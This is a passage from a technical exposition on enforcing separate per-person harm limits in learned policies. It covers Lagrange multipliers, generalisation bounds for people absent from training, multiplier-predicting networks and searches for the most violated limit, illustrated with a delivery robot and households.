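Separate limits made the worst cases much better in all three tasks. They also improved the main objective in two tasks, while in the third, tool calling, the difference from an average limit was within the spread between runs. Hounie and colleagues explain that a single multiplier penalizes easy cases too much and hard cases too little. In re-ranking, tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones.

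In the safety task, the model trained with separate limits refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5% on a helpfulness benchmark. Models trained with an average limit or a competing method lost 9% at the same refusal rate.

This is good evidence that separate limits help the worst-off cases, including cases outside the training data. But the test cases come from the same sources as the training cases, and each is a single input rather than a person whom the policy affects repeatedly. A limit on every case is also stricter than a limit on a person's average harm, because for people it would correspond to a limit on every encounter.

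### People who were not in the training data

A person who was absent during training has no multiplier. They are protected only as far as the policy treats them like similar people who were there. Boero and colleagues study when this works for limits that must hold in almost every case. They bound the difference between the optimal value of the dual problem on the training sample and its true optimal value by

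2ζ₀ + γζ,

where γ is the largest correct multiplier. The terms ζ₀ and ζ measure how far averages over the training cases can be from the true averages, for the objective and the limited loss. They typically shrink like 1/√N with N training cases. If the largest multiplier is 100 instead of 1, the second term therefore needs 10,000 times as many cases to become equally small.

In this Lagrangian, a limit's multiplier is its effect on the objective divided by how often that kind of case occurs. Suppose protecting wheelchair users reduces a robot's average reward by 0.05 per unit of protection. Their multiplier is 0.5 if they are involved in a tenth of all encounters, and 50 if they are involved in one in a thousand. The largest multipliers belong to people who are rarely encountered and whose protection reduces reward the most, and a training sample is likely to contain too few of them.

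An example adapted from Boero and colleagues shows how slowly more data can help. Suppose a policy has one setting, θ, which equals the harm it causes each person. The reward is higher the closer θ is to 1, and people's limits range from 0 to 1. Only θ = 0 satisfies everyone's limit, but optimizing under N people's limits sets θ to the lowest of those N. If limits are evenly spread, the lowest of 100 is typically about 0.007, and the lowest of 10,000 is about 0.00007.

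Suppose very low limits are rare, so that the share of people with a limit below x is e^(1 − 1/x). The lowest of 100 limits is then typically 0.17, and the lowest of 10,000 is 0.09. With 100 known limits, about 0.7% of people have a limit below θ in both cases, but the harm to the person with the lowest limit can exceed that limit by 0.17 here, compared with 0.007 in the first case. Using a sample of limits can therefore protect nearly everyone while giving little information about how far the harm to the remaining few exceeds their limits.

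Capping the multipliers improves the bound but relaxes the harm limits of the people who need the largest multipliers. Measuring newcomers' harm as soon as they arrive and giving them their own multipliers protects them better than a cap does.

### A network that outputs the multipliers

When there are too many people to list, a neural network can calculate each person's multiplier from features such as where they live or how close the robot passes. The program then stores only the network's parameters ψ, and a newcomer gets a multiplier immediately. The wireless prediction network calculates starting values for the multipliers this way. Uslu and colleagues trained both neural networks on 100 users and found that they transferred well to wireless networks of up to 400 users at the same density.

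The risk is greater when the network keeps producing the multipliers and dual ascent trains it directly. If λ_ψ(x_i) is the output for a person with features x_i, one small step changes person j's multiplier by about

η Σ_i k_ij (J_i − d_i), where k_ij = ∇λ_ψ(x_i) · ∇λ_ψ(x_j).

The gradients are with respect to ψ, so k_ij measures how much an update for person i also moves person j's multiplier. With separate multipliers, k_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise.

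Suppose two households have similar features, with k = 1 for a household's own violation and 0.9 for the other's. If household A is 0.2 above its limit and household B is 0.2 below, A's multiplier rises by η(0.2 − 0.18) = 0.02η, a tenth of the 0.2η it would gain if updated alone. If both are 0.2 above their limits, each multiplier rises by 0.38η, nearly twice what it would gain alone. The network therefore responds too strongly to what similar people have in common and too weakly to their differences.

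Overlapping harm gradients have the same effect, and the two effects multiply. For the 100 neighbours with a harm-gradient cosine of 0.9, the shared pattern of violations had an eigenvalue of 90.1. If their multipliers also overlap by 0.9, the eigenvalue rises to 90.1², or about 8,100. The damping ratio falls from 0.02 to 0.002, so the swings barely fade. Differences between people also take about 75 time units, instead of 10, to shrink to a third. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same problem when each state has its own multiplier.

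People with identical features lose the most protection, because the network always gives them the same multiplier. That multiplier settles when their total harm equals their total limit, so their separate limits act as one total limit again. If the two households near the delivery robot have identical features, the policy can again cause all 0.5 disturbances per trip at household A and none at B.

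Combining the network with an augmented Lagrangian restores much of the separate protection, because the quadratic penalty depends on each person's own harm. The weight on household A's harm becomes λ + c(a − 0.3) and the weight on B's λ + c(b − 0.2), with the same λ from the network. With c = 20, the robot settles where these weights equal the 4 and 3 minutes that the routes save, at λ = 3.5, a = 0.325 and b = 0.175. Sharing λ now puts household A 0.025 above its limit instead of 0.2. This works only if the program measures each household's harm separately during the policy updates.

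Another option is to store a small correction for each known person and add it to the network's output. Newcomers would start with the network's estimate, and their own measurements would then adjust the correction. Uslu and colleagues' system is similar, since its network sets only the starting point.

### Searching for the most violated limit

Some sets of limits are too large to list. Suppose a designer wants to limit the average harm to every group that a combination of 20 yes-or-no traits can describe. Each trait can be yes, no or ignored, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, overlapping groups. A program can search for the group with the largest violation without checking every group, by training a model to predict from people's traits how far their harm is above the limit.

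The program also has to remember what it found before. If it penalizes only the household that is worst off at the moment, the delivery robot moves from A's route to B's, and then back to A's once B is the worst off. One solution is to fix a total weight Λ and set

λ_i = Λ × (share of rounds so far in which limit i was the most violated).

A round in which every limit holds doesn't count toward anyone's share. The program adds at most one limit to its list per round, so after 1,000 rounds it stores at most 1,000 multipliers, even if there are billions of limits. Like any cap on the multipliers, Λ must be at least as large as the total the limits require.

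People share the search, so someone whose violation is not the largest gets no weight until the larger ones have shrunk. The ranking also depends on the units. A person with a limit of 0.01 who suffers harm of 0.06 ranks below a person with a limit of 0.5 who suffers 0.6, although the first suffers six times their limit. Dividing each violation by that person's limit would reverse the order. A group limit is weaker still, because it restricts only the group's average harm, and one member can bear most of it.

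Noise is a more serious problem when the search covers individuals. Suppose 999 people are 0.05 below their limits, one person is 0.3 above, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Among so many people, the largest error is usually more than three standard deviations, so someone who is below their limit will typically appear to be about 0.6 above it. The search picks the one person who is actually above their limit in only about 8% of rounds.

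Averaging each person's harm over 16 rounds cuts the error to 0.05, and the search then finds the right person almost every time. But the program has to store a running average for every person, which takes as much memory as storing a multiplier for each. The search is therefore more useful for large groups, where averaging over members already removes most of the noise.
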